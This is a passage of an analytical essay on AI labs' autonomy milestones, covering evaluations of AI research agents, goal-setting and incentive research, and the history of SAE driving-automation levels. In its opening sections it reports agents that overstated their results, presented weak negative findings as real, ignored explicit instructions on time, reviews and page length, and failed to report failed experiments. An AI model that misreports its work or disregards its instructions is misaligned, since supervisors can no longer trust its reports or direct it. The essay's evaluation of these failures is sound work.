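
Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 of model credit, further credit for GPUs, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions.

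The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas close to those of the human researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found that they didn't work, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers criticised their drafts dozens of times, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They spent less than half of their model credit.

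The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. That could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but the reviewers' complaints were too basic for such bias to explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, and saw nearly all of the same failures.

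This test is far too hard for an intern. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, and few human interns could produce a NeurIPS paper in six days with no supervisor. But one failure is relevant to interns, because a system that works under human direction should follow easy instructions. The agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be.

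Epoch AI ran an evaluation even closer to the work of an AI lab, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human method, self-distillation policy optimization, has an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 70, the agent's would have raised it to 53.

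GPT-5.6 Sol produced that result, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached only 2%. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups, which matters a lot for anyone who plans to delegate research and read the summary. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method. They already knew about that method from their training, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

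Inventing a training method is a researcher's job, so this test is also more relevant to the 2028 goal than to the intern. Both tests relied mainly on models older than September's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers more recent models. In November, Epoch gave six of them tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, a fairly well-defined task.

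OpenAI's staff gave a similar account in interviews for the November report. According to The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the long first stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

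### Has research sped up?

A useful automated intern should help the lab that uses it get more done, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credits AI with a similar effect there. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article connects this with Google's faster release schedule and describes the approach as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

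The remark is weak evidence of a speed-up. Under the article's broad definition, any useful coding assistant at an AI lab contributes to recursive self-improvement, and a lab can release models more often without its best model improving any faster. The Google data that Naam analysed also suggest that the company's agents were reliable only on very short tasks, though that alone doesn't rule out a speed-up.

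The evidence of a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. As The Rundown AI points out, this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

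OpenAI didn't claim a particular speed-up for its research as a whole. It warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the growth in agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks. If coding took up half the time on a project and agents make coding ten times faster, the project still takes more than half as long as before. The tasks that are hardest to automate then take up most of the researchers' time.

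### Which kind of intern does the evidence support?

OpenAI's September definition is the easiest to meet, and its agents almost certainly meet it. They carry out well-defined research tasks every day, under direction, and succeed often enough that researchers keep giving them more. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, so the exact figure means little, but the answers suggest that respondents find the agents useful.

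The evidence for tasks of a few days is weaker. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks, but didn't mention this contribution in the 81-page document it published about the models' testing and safety. Their own experiments probably support OpenAI's claim better, since the agents completed all of the engineering for a six-day project without help. The definition doesn't require a particular success rate, so a few cases like these are enough to meet it.

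An agent that completes 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided falls short of the "autonomous" intern of March 2026, because it can't be relied on to work by itself for a day, let alone several. It could qualify in selected areas, such as monitoring training runs, but that is a much narrower job than research.

The agents are better than a human intern in some ways and worse in others. They know far more than any intern and can work on several projects at once. Needing help at least once in a day-long task is normal for an intern, and most would ask more often. But a good intern learns from the first week's corrections, tells their supervisor when an experiment has failed, and respects the page limit. Outside tests found agents unreliable at reporting failed experiments and keeping to page limits. The agents are probably best described as very fast research assistants whose work someone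 has to check, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than "automated research intern" suggests.

Like Google's token counts, OpenAI's measurements give more weight to agents than to tool-like systems. A decisive idea that a researcher got from a single chat answer would barely change any of these measurements.

### What would count as an automated researcher?

The 2028 goal needs a clearer test than the intern had. Kahn describes the future system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That would be a sensible test, because the intern doesn't do this. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. If agents chose the ideas and judged the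 results, while people still decided on scaling and release, OpenAI would have a researcher that worked under human supervision.

The tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues come much closer to showing that a lab has built an automated researcher than more agent-workdays or a 90% success rate on four-hour tasks would. A lab could have both of those while people made all the decisions about what to try. An automated researcher should be able to match a recent human method it has never seen, on many problems rather than one, and write papers that the original researchers would accept. It should also report its failures accurately, because a supervisor who can't trust the reports has to repeat the work.

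Another sign would be a major model whose central ideas came from agents. OpenAI's staff already give Codex some credit for GPT-6.2 Astra, though "helped generate" could mean anything from suggesting the idea to running the experiment that confirmed it. A record of who proposed what, kept during the work, would be far more convincing than interviews afterwards.

OpenAI could settle most of the argument in advance by publishing the tasks, the required success rate and the amount of human help it will allow, and by letting outsiders grade the results. It published its definition of the intern on the same day that it gave its verdict on whether the definition had been met.

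## How can a milestone change what a company builds?

A milestone such as OpenAI's automated AI researcher could change what the company builds if other people start planning around it, if staff concentrate on it and neglect other things, or if the company rewards different projects because of it. Sociologists, psychologists and economists have studied these effects for decades, mostly outside AI. The milestone might instead only describe work the company would have done anyway.

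### When a promise becomes a requirement

Engineers often have to promise a technology before it exists, because they need money and staff to build it. The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that such a promise can turn into an obligation once enough people accept it. The thesis's cases include the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Van Lente and Arie Rip developed the idea further in 1998, describing how a promise gets onto an agenda and people then treat it as something that has to happen.

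*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes the process as a cycle that starts with a vague picture of a possible future. People then work out which specific functions the technology would need, and these requirements justify a funded project with some protection from competing demands. The cycle may repeat many times, and the gap between the promise and the actual technology often narrows, but not always.

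OpenAI's 2028 goal could easily turn a vague picture, AI that does research, into specific projects. An agent that does research would need to keep track of a project for weeks, recover from failed experiments and report its results accurately, and each of these abilities could get its own team and GPUs. A manager who wanted to spend less on long-running agents would then have to explain how OpenAI could meet its goal without them, even if nobody had shown that such agents were the best way to speed up research.

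Moore's law is the best-known example of an expectation that people organised their work around. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the rate to about every two years. Chipmakers planned on that pace, though no law of physics sets it, and in the 1990s the American semiconductor industry built it into a shared roadmap that later became international. The roadmap listed, years in advance, how small chip features would have to be and what materials and machines that would take. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where they were needed. A company that made lenses for chip factories had to keep to the schedule because its customers and rivals were planning on it too.

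The prediction therefore helped make itself true through the roadmap, but engineers also had to keep finding ways to shrink transistors, and customers had to keep buying the resulting chips.

AI milestones don't coordinate an industry nearly as tightly. Each lab writes its own, and no supplier has to deliver a part that fits OpenAI Level 4. They can still affect outsiders. For example, Anthropic used its forecast of powerful AI to ask the US government for more electricity, which began to turn a promise into a requirement. But data centres can run chatbots as well as agents, so this requirement favoured AI in general over other uses of electricity, without favouring agents over tools.

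A milestone is more likely to favour agents through the roles it gives people. Borup and Konrad point out that a vision of a technology usually contains a script for how its developers and users will behave. In Anthropic's roadmap, for example, the 2025 user hands over hours of work and waits for the result. A designer who follows that script will work on progress reports and approval screens. One who imagines the user as an operator, in Feng and colleagues' sense, would focus on better suggestions and easier editing.

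Expectations can also lose their power suddenly, when hype gives way to disappointment. Some of their apparent influence is only a change of label. Borup and Konrad describe nanotechnology as an umbrella term that brought together existing work in materials physics, chemistry and other fields, and some scientists found the label limiting as well as useful. "Agentic" may well be a similar umbrella term, since Google has applied it to a search feature that answers a single question. The number of products a company calls agents is therefore poor evidence that it has changed what it builds.

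### What specific goals leave out

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham are the leading advocates of goal setting, one of the most heavily tested ideas in management research. Across hundreds of experiments, people given specific, challenging goals did better than people told to do their best. Locke and Latham also found that people perform better as goals get harder, provided they are committed to the goal, able to reach it and free of conflicting goals.

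Given these findings, some AI milestones should have much more effect than others. "An automated research intern by September 2026" is challenging and has a date, so staff can work towards it. OpenAI's undated levels and Google's agentic era seem unlikely to make anyone work harder.

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argue that goals work because they focus attention, and that they do harm for the same reason. In one experiment they describe, students proofread a paragraph that contained both grammatical errors and obvious content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told specifically to correct the grammar or the content.

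Adding a second goal may not solve the problem. In another experiment, participants choosing stocks had goals for both the quantity and the quality of their work. When both goals were difficult, they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to goals that are easier to reach and measure. If so, a lab that wanted agents to work longer and show better judgement would probably get the longer hours first.

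The Ford Pinto is a famous example of how targets can change a product. In the late 1960s Ford set out to build a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000", in time for 1970. To meet the deadline, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the finished car could catch fire when hit. Ford met its deadline and its targets for weight and price, but compromised safety, for which it had set no target. Ford was also losing customers to foreign makers of small cars, so it might have rushed the Pinto out even without these targets.

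Locke and Latham made a similar complaint about the whole article in their reply, *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009), arguing that the case against goals rested largely on anecdotes. Their tone was unusually sharp for a management journal. CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* quotes their advice that the critics stop being "reporters with an axe to grind".

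In their reply, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics agreed that anecdotes can't prove causation but offered another, about General Motors. In 2002 the company had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks, and its executives wore pins with the number 29 to show their commitment to reaching 29%. The company expanded interest-free loans and other incentives to get there, and lost money on the cars it sold.

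The exchange was more useful on cheating. An experiment by some of the critics had found that people with specific, challenging goals were more likely to misreport their performance, especially when they had narrowly missed the target. Locke and Latham accepted the result but asked whether it was typical. Ordóñez and colleagues replied that it wasn't, because the tasks in most goal-setting experiments leave little room for cheating, taking excessive risks or neglecting something the experimenter isn't measuring. That explains well why harm rarely appears in the experiments, but it doesn't show how much harm there is in real companies, which Ordóñez and colleagues admit is hard to learn from laboratory studies.

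Both sides agree that specific goals narrow people's focus, which is the effect that matters for AI milestones. It is less clear how much this applies in a company with thousands of employees. The students in the proofreading study each had one goal and one page. Most engineers encounter a company-wide milestone through their own team's targets, if at all, and a team that works on search summaries may never think about automated researchers.

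A company can also set ambitious goals without fixing on one answer too early. For complex tasks, Locke and Latham recommend learning goals over performance goals, partly because of an air traffic control simulation in which a performance goal interfered with learning the task. An AI lab's learning goal might be to find out which parts of research AI can speed up most, and how. Unlike a goal to automate the researcher, this would leave open whether an agent or a tool works best.

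### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

Economists reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone loses sight of the goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. (Economists call the employee an "agent", in a sense unrelated to AI agents.) Paying more for a task makes people work harder, but it also affects how they divide their attention among their duties.

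One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Even teachers who valued curiosity would be paid nothing extra for encouraging it.

A small version of the model shows the effect in an AI lab. Suppose a team divides its effort between making AI complete tasks autonomously (t1) and making AI that helps a user think (t2). The team gets a reward of b1 for each unit of the first and b2 for each unit of the second. Rewards could be bonuses, but also promotions, praise or the satisfaction of doing the work. The team's cost, in time and trouble, is

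(t1² + t2²)/2 + k·t1·t2

Because of the squares, each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how the two tasks affect each other. If k is above zero, working on one task makes the other harder.

The team adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. The next unit of autonomy work costs t1 + k·t2, and the next unit of work on helping users costs t2 + k·t1. Setting these equal to the rewards gives

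b1 = t1 + k·t2

b2 = t2 + k·t1

and solving the two equations together gives

t1 = (b1 − k·b2)/(1 − k²)

t2 = (b2 − k·b1)/(1 − k²)

Now suppose a new milestone leads the company to raise b1 while b2 stays at 1. Each cell in the table gives t1 first, then t2.

| Value of k | b1 = 1 | b1 = 1.5 | b1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the tasks compete) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 | 2 and 0 |
| 0 (the tasks are independent) | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
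| −0.5 (the tasks help each other) | 2 and 2 | 2.67 and 2.33 | 3.33 and 2.67 |

In the top row, the team stops helping users think once the reward for autonomy doubles, even though the reward for helping them stays the same. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 2, so a manager who looked only at the total would think the new policy was a success.

The company could produce the same shift without paying more for autonomy. If k is 0.5 and the company leaves b1 at 1 but halves b2, autonomy work rises to 1 and work on helping users again falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive, as a lab does when it closes a side project.

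When the tasks compete more strongly, a smaller difference in reward is enough to stop work on helping users. That work reaches zero when b1 equals b2/k, which is double b2 if k is 0.5 but only about 11% above b2 if k is 0.9.

### What k means in an AI lab

In a lab, k mostly depends on how much agent and tool projects share staff and GPUs. An engineer who spends a month teaching an agent to recover from errors can't spend that month improving an editor, and a GPU running week-long training tasks can't also run experiments on a writing assistant. The scarcer good engineers and GPUs are, the higher k is likely to be.

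For some work, k is probably negative. A model that reasons better, as o1 did, is useful both for planning an agent's next step and for answering a hard question. Work on agents can also help tools, since an agent that learns to test its own code should be better at explaining a bug to a programmer. In such cases, pursuing a milestone for agents would improve tools too, as the bottom row of the table shows.

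The sign of k therefore probably depends on the kind of work. Pretraining a general model should benefit both autonomous agents and tools for users who want to do the thinking themselves, while product design is more likely to involve a choice between them. A team that makes an agent good at working without its user learns little about how to help a user who wants to do the thinking. If this is right, a milestone would do less damage to a lab's underlying models than to the variety of products built on them.

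Competition between tasks is a problem mainly when one is harder to measure. If a company could measure both equally well, it could raise b2 along with b1. Autonomous work is fairly easy to score in programming, where a test can show whether the code runs. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a conversation helped someone understand their own problem, although a lab could measure part of this by testing people before and after the conversation.

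Holmstrom and Milgrom show that offering no bonus can be best, even for a task that is easy to measure. Homeowners, for example, rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, though delays are common and unpleasant. If the owner can't measure attention to detail, a bonus for speed would draw effort away from it. A fixed payment works better, as long as the builder takes enough pride in the job to do some good work without a bonus. AI researchers often care about their work too, so a lab that wants good tools might do best to keep rewards for autonomy small.

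Another remedy is to divide the work. In the model, the employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and those that are hardest to measure to another, then offer strong incentives only to the first. A lab could have a separate tools team with its own GPUs and no autonomy targets. This would bring k closer to zero for the people involved, but executives would still decide how many GPUs each team got, and a milestone could influence that decision.

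There is some real-world evidence that companies behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on whether electronics firms used their own salespeople or independent representatives. The best predictor of a firm employing its own was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. This fits the idea that firms avoid strong incentives when they can't measure performance well, but it falls far short of showing that a public milestone changes what engineers build.

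### What signs would a milestone leave?

A company might build more agents simply because customers pay for them. In the model, higher demand for agents raises b1 just as a milestone would, and the team responds in the same way. Evidence that a milestone made a difference should include changes that follow its announcement, that the company attributes to it, and that revenue can't fully explain.

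Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but it proves little by itself. Executives can adopt a goal long before they publish it, so the date staff first heard about it is more useful than the date of the press release. A new model might also make agents practical for the first time, leading a company both to announce a milestone and to start an agent product. The product would then follow the milestone without being a result of it.

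A document that gives the milestone as a reason for the change is stronger evidence, particularly a budget request or staffing plan written before the decision. Executives who explain a reorganisation afterwards have an incentive to present it as part of a long-term plan. People or GPUs also have to move from one kind of work to another, because a team can rename its product without changing what it builds.

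When a company with an autonomy milestone builds agents, expected revenue is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A lab that spends heavily on an agent nobody can buy yet may be following its milestone, or it may expect to sell the agent later. One test is to compare companies with similar customers but different milestones. If they all moved towards agents at about the same time, demand or better technology is a more likely cause than the milestones.

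Deadlines offer another test, because customers have no reason to care about a date that a lab chose. Ordóñez and colleagues warn that people often treat a goal as a ceiling and relax once they reach it, like a salesperson who meets the monthly quota and spends the rest of the month playing golf. A burst of work on agents just before a deadline, followed by a lull, would therefore suggest that the milestone affected the lab's work, whereas steady growth that tracked sales would suggest that it had no effect.

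If the problem is that tools compete with agents for resources, tools should suffer most where the two share engineers and GPUs, and much less where a separate team builds the tools. This is hard to see in a growing lab, where a tools team can expand every year while its share of the company's GPUs shrinks. The most convincing case would be a lab that took staff off a popular and profitable tool and named the milestone as the reason in a memo written at the time. Labs rarely publish such memos, so outsiders usually have to rely on job adverts, leaked plans and what executives choose to tell reporters.

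## What did automation levels do to the car industry?

The car industry has had a scale for autonomy since January 2014, so there is a long record of how companies have used it. SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the scale in a standard called J3016, which sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5. Google DeepMind's researchers modeled their own autonomy levels on it. The SAE levels seem to have changed how carmakers described their plans, and which laws applied to them, much more than what they built.

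### Who does what at each level?

J3016 divides driving into three jobs: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it, and taking over when something goes wrong (the "fallback"). It excludes choosing where to go. The table follows SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| SAE Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Where it works |
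|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | A person who must stay ready to drive | Limited conditions |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
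| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical skilled driver could drive |

A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver can look away, as long as they take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4 the driver can sleep, because if nobody responds when the car reaches the end of the motorway, it moves to safety, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder.

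The last column is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and particular districts. One can tell little about how hard a system is to build from its level without also knowing its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that copes with open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE's committee acknowledges that the division of work and the conditions are separate, and that its scale "collapses these two axes" for simplicity.

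The levels also apply to features, not to whole cars. One car could have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks it. The committee says that nobody can determine a feature's level by testing it, because the level describes what the manufacturer intended. A Level 3 feature is still Level 3 if the driver misuses it by falling asleep, and a prototype meant for Level 4 is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. This is close to Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision.

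The committee presents the levels as descriptive and calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers are names, like those on football shirts, so Level 4 isn't supposed to be better or more sophisticated than Level 2, or to arrive later.

### From undersea robots to cars

Numbered scales of automation are much older than self-driving cars. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer, in a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. At the fifth level, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it tells the person what it is going to do early enough for them to stop it. At the tenth, it decides whether to act and whether to tell the person.

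Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody yet knew how to build fully autonomous undersea robots. They recommended adding modest computer help while people continued to plan and make decisions, and weren't urging engineers to move up this scale. Sheridan later doubted whether such scales could become practical tools for designers.

By 2012 the US Department of Defense had paid for many studies of "levels of autonomy" for drones and other unmanned vehicles. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the department's own advisers on the Defense Science Board, recommended abandoning the idea. The board thought the military was making too little use of proven autonomous features such as automatic take-off and landing. But a drone does several things at once, and no single level describes one that flies itself between two points while a person interprets what its camera sees.

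The board's more important complaint was that treating the levels as a "developmental roadmap" had focused attention on machines, when designers should have been thinking about machines and operators working together. The resulting designs had specific new functions but lacked "overall resilient capability". The board wanted designers to ask which decisions the computer should make for each person involved, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how that should change during a mission. It also wanted them to state the trade-offs of each choice. For instance, a system that produces more precise results in familiar situations may cope worse with surprises.

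This is direct testimony from people who had reviewed the programmes that an autonomy ladder can distort what engineers build, though it's a judgement and not a measurement. The board also blamed poor design for high staffing costs and new kinds of failure, including friendly-fire deaths, but it's hard to tell how much a chart of levels contributed to either.

The car industry adopted levels soon afterwards. In 2013 Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, each had a scale. The German scale ended with systems that recognised their own limits. SAE's committee largely took over that scale and added Level 5, for a car that could drive wherever a person could.

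SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), the first version of J3016, gave complete definitions only for conditional, high and full automation. It described the lower levels as "points of reference", so driver assistance, the most tool-like kind of automation, was treated as background. A summary from the time, reprinted in OEM Off-Highway's *Automated driving*, described "a step-wise progression through the levels", which sounds a lot like a ranking, although by 2018 the standard included a statement that the levels were not one.

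SAE revised the standard in 2016, 2018, 2021 and September 2026. The newest version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps the six levels but changes their short descriptions. Level 2, previously "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". Carmakers had asked for more clarity on this point. Their American trade group, Auto Innovators (2022), told SAE in a March 2022 letter that it was worried about "persistent confusion" between Level 2 and higher levels, particularly over what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

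### Google and Ford skip the middle

Google made its most important decision about automation before J3016 existed. In autumn 2012 it lent some employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars showed that the employees soon stopped watching. One turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. Google gave up on the product and set out to build a car that needed no driver, a project it renamed Waymo in 2016. It skipped what SAE would later call Levels 2 and 3 because of how people behaved in the cars, and SAE's levels can't have influenced that decision.

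Ford is a better test because it put an SAE Level in its public plans. In August 2016 it promised a Level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in commercial service by 2021. Its executives said they had given up on getting there through a series of driver-assistance products. Ford had run into the same problem as Google, since its engineers kept dozing off while supervising test cars. It then committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a start-up that would build the driving system.

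The service never arrived. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen, Argo's other main backer, shut the company down, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Ford moved its spending to what it called Level 2+ and Level 3 systems. In December 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* reported that a Ford hands-free system was aimed at an electric pickup costing $28,350 (Walford, 2026).

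Ford's promise was specific, difficult, public and dated, so research on goal setting would predict a large effect. The promise may well have helped Argo get funding. But Ford would probably have spent heavily on driverless cars whatever it called them, because General Motors, Uber and others were pursuing the same market and investors expected robotaxis to be hugely profitable. The milestone didn't save the project when costs grew and the revenue didn't appear.

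"Level 2+" also breaks SAE's rules, which forbid fractional or qualified levels. Carmakers use the label anyway, presumably to get credit for a system that is better than an ordinary Level 2 one. The plus sign only helps if customers and investors think higher numbers are better, so the industry clearly reads the scale as a ranking.

### Mercedes moves down a level

Mercedes-Benz moved up the automation levels one at a time. German regulators approved its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021, and it went on sale the next year. Drivers could watch a film while the system drove, but only in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, a limit that later rose to 95 km/h. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was weak and the system was expensive.

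Law and engineering explain much of this. The international rules under which Germany approved Drive Pilot originally limited such systems to 60 km/h. A Level 3 car must also keep driving safely until its driver responds, so it needs backup brakes, steering and sensors that a Level 2 car can do without. Customers were paying for a lot of equipment that they could use only in traffic jams. SAE's scale may have contributed by making "first approved Level 3 car" a title worth having, which Mercedes advertised.

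Walford reported that Mercedes would bring its next product, MB.Drive Assist Pro, to selected Californian cities from December 2026. It drives from one point to another, but the driver has to supervise it, so it counts as Level 2. It also has to deal with junctions, pedestrians and traffic lights, none of which appear in a motorway jam. The new system is therefore arguably more capable than the company's earlier one, even though it ranks a level lower on SAE's scale.

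### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo aimed for Level 4 and has stayed there. In 2018 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said he wasn't sure the industry would ever reach Level 5 and that it was "sort of silly" to think about. The company opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Each expansion enlarges the operational design domain but leaves the level the same, so the scale captures almost none of what Waymo has achieved since 2020. By December 2026 robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents, according to Walford.

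Level 4 also covers only the driving. Walford reported that Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, totaling $957,008.

Tesla instead sold a system that drivers had to supervise, and kept improving it in the hope of eventually removing the supervision. In June 2025 it started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at first with an employee in the car to monitor the ride. Walford reported that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the purpose-built Cybercab, speed in school zones. The review doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

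All four companies had the same automation scale from 2014. Waymo skipped the middle levels, Ford tried to skip them but later returned to them, Mercedes reached Level 3 and then moved back to a lower level, and Tesla worked up from Level 2. If the scale had strongly influenced what companies built, their routes should have been more alike. But this comparison can't detect an effect that all four shared, such as a tendency to concentrate on replacing the driver.

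### When the law uses the levels

The best evidence that the levels changed a company's behaviour comes from regulation in California. The state required companies testing Level 3, 4 or 5 systems on its roads to get a permit and publish reports. Tesla told the state's regulators that its "Full Self-Driving" beta software was Level 2, which let it have customers try out the unfinished software on public streets without meeting those requirements.

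Under J3016, a vehicle's automation level depends on the manufacturer's intentions. *Automation Levels for Vehicle Testing* (2021), a blog post later marked as obsolete, argued that regulations should instead consider how people operate a vehicle during testing, and named Tesla's programme as the most worrying case. Tesla may sincerely have designed the software for supervised use. But once legal duties start at Level 3, a company has a good reason to describe its product as Level 2, even while its marketing suggests the product can do more.

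### Did the numbers mislead people?

The levels' effects on how people think are harder to date than a factory closure or a permit. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews years of criticism of J3016, including a 2020 article by the social researchers Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe. According to its summary, Stayton and Stilgoe objected that the levels imply that automation increases in a straight line and directly replaces human tasks, and that more of it is always better. They also thought the scale neglected cooperation between people and machines, and the roads and other infrastructure that automated vehicles need.

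Hopkins and Schwanen (2021), in *Talking about automated vehicles*, call such consequences "performative effects", meaning that the way something is described helps to shape it. They argue that engineers and other experts have dominated the discussion, and that a wider range of people should have a say in the future of transport.

Railways make this criticism more convincing. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, using fairly simple technology, because its tracks are closed to other traffic. A city could also get driverless transport by changing the route instead of building a cleverer vehicle, but SAE's scale would rate such a system as only Level 4 in a very narrow domain. Still, it seems harsh to criticise a scale of driving automation for covering only driving, and money and competition would have pushed carmakers towards cleverer cars anyway.

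Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no Level 3 car was on sale there. Product names probably contributed more to this confusion than J3016, which few drivers have read. In the same research, names containing "auto" made people feel less responsible for driving safely than names containing "assist" did.

Specialists also struggle with the terms. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, but J3016 excludes it from the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. They appear to mean lane centring, which steers continuously and so qualifies as Level 1.

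Level 3 has attracted the most technical criticism. Under its definition, the person is expected to respond appropriately when the car requests help, even though they were allowed to stop paying attention. If they don't respond, the car might stop in its lane, but J3016 doesn't require this and treats it as outside the scale. *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018) proposed two ways to repair the definition. Sheridan had also helped devise the ten levels of 1978. Better wording would make the duties clearer, but it wouldn't ensure that a driver who had fallen asleep would respond.

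### Why regulators kept the levels

Regulators use the levels to tell whether a person was supposed to be watching the road. The US Department of Transportation used all six in its federal policy on automated vehicles, which Heavy Duty Trucking credited with making J3016 the de facto global standard. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems separately from those involving Levels 3 to 5. If both groups had the same label, investigators would find it much harder to tell whether people were failing to supervise their cars or the cars were driving badly.

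The category also matters in international regulation. In June 2026 governments approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). "Automated driving system" is J3016's term for Levels 3 to 5.

The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* argues that nobody enforces the levels, so companies interpret them however they like. That is a fair description of advertising, but it is less true where a law refers to the levels. A regulator can then challenge a company's claim, though the regulator has to argue about what the company intended.

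Several critics have proposed replacements for J3016. In *Safe Autonomy*, PAVE, a group that educates the public about automated vehicles, recommends categories based on how people will use a car. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, distinguishes assisted, automated and autonomous driving. Both alternatives drop the numbers but keep the information about what the driver has to do. If they work as well as J3016, the ranking wasn't what made J3016 useful. Kim and colleagues conclude that it is hard to design a clearly better scheme than J3016, although their evidence about what people need from one comes mainly from a workshop with seven experts.

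### What carries over to AI

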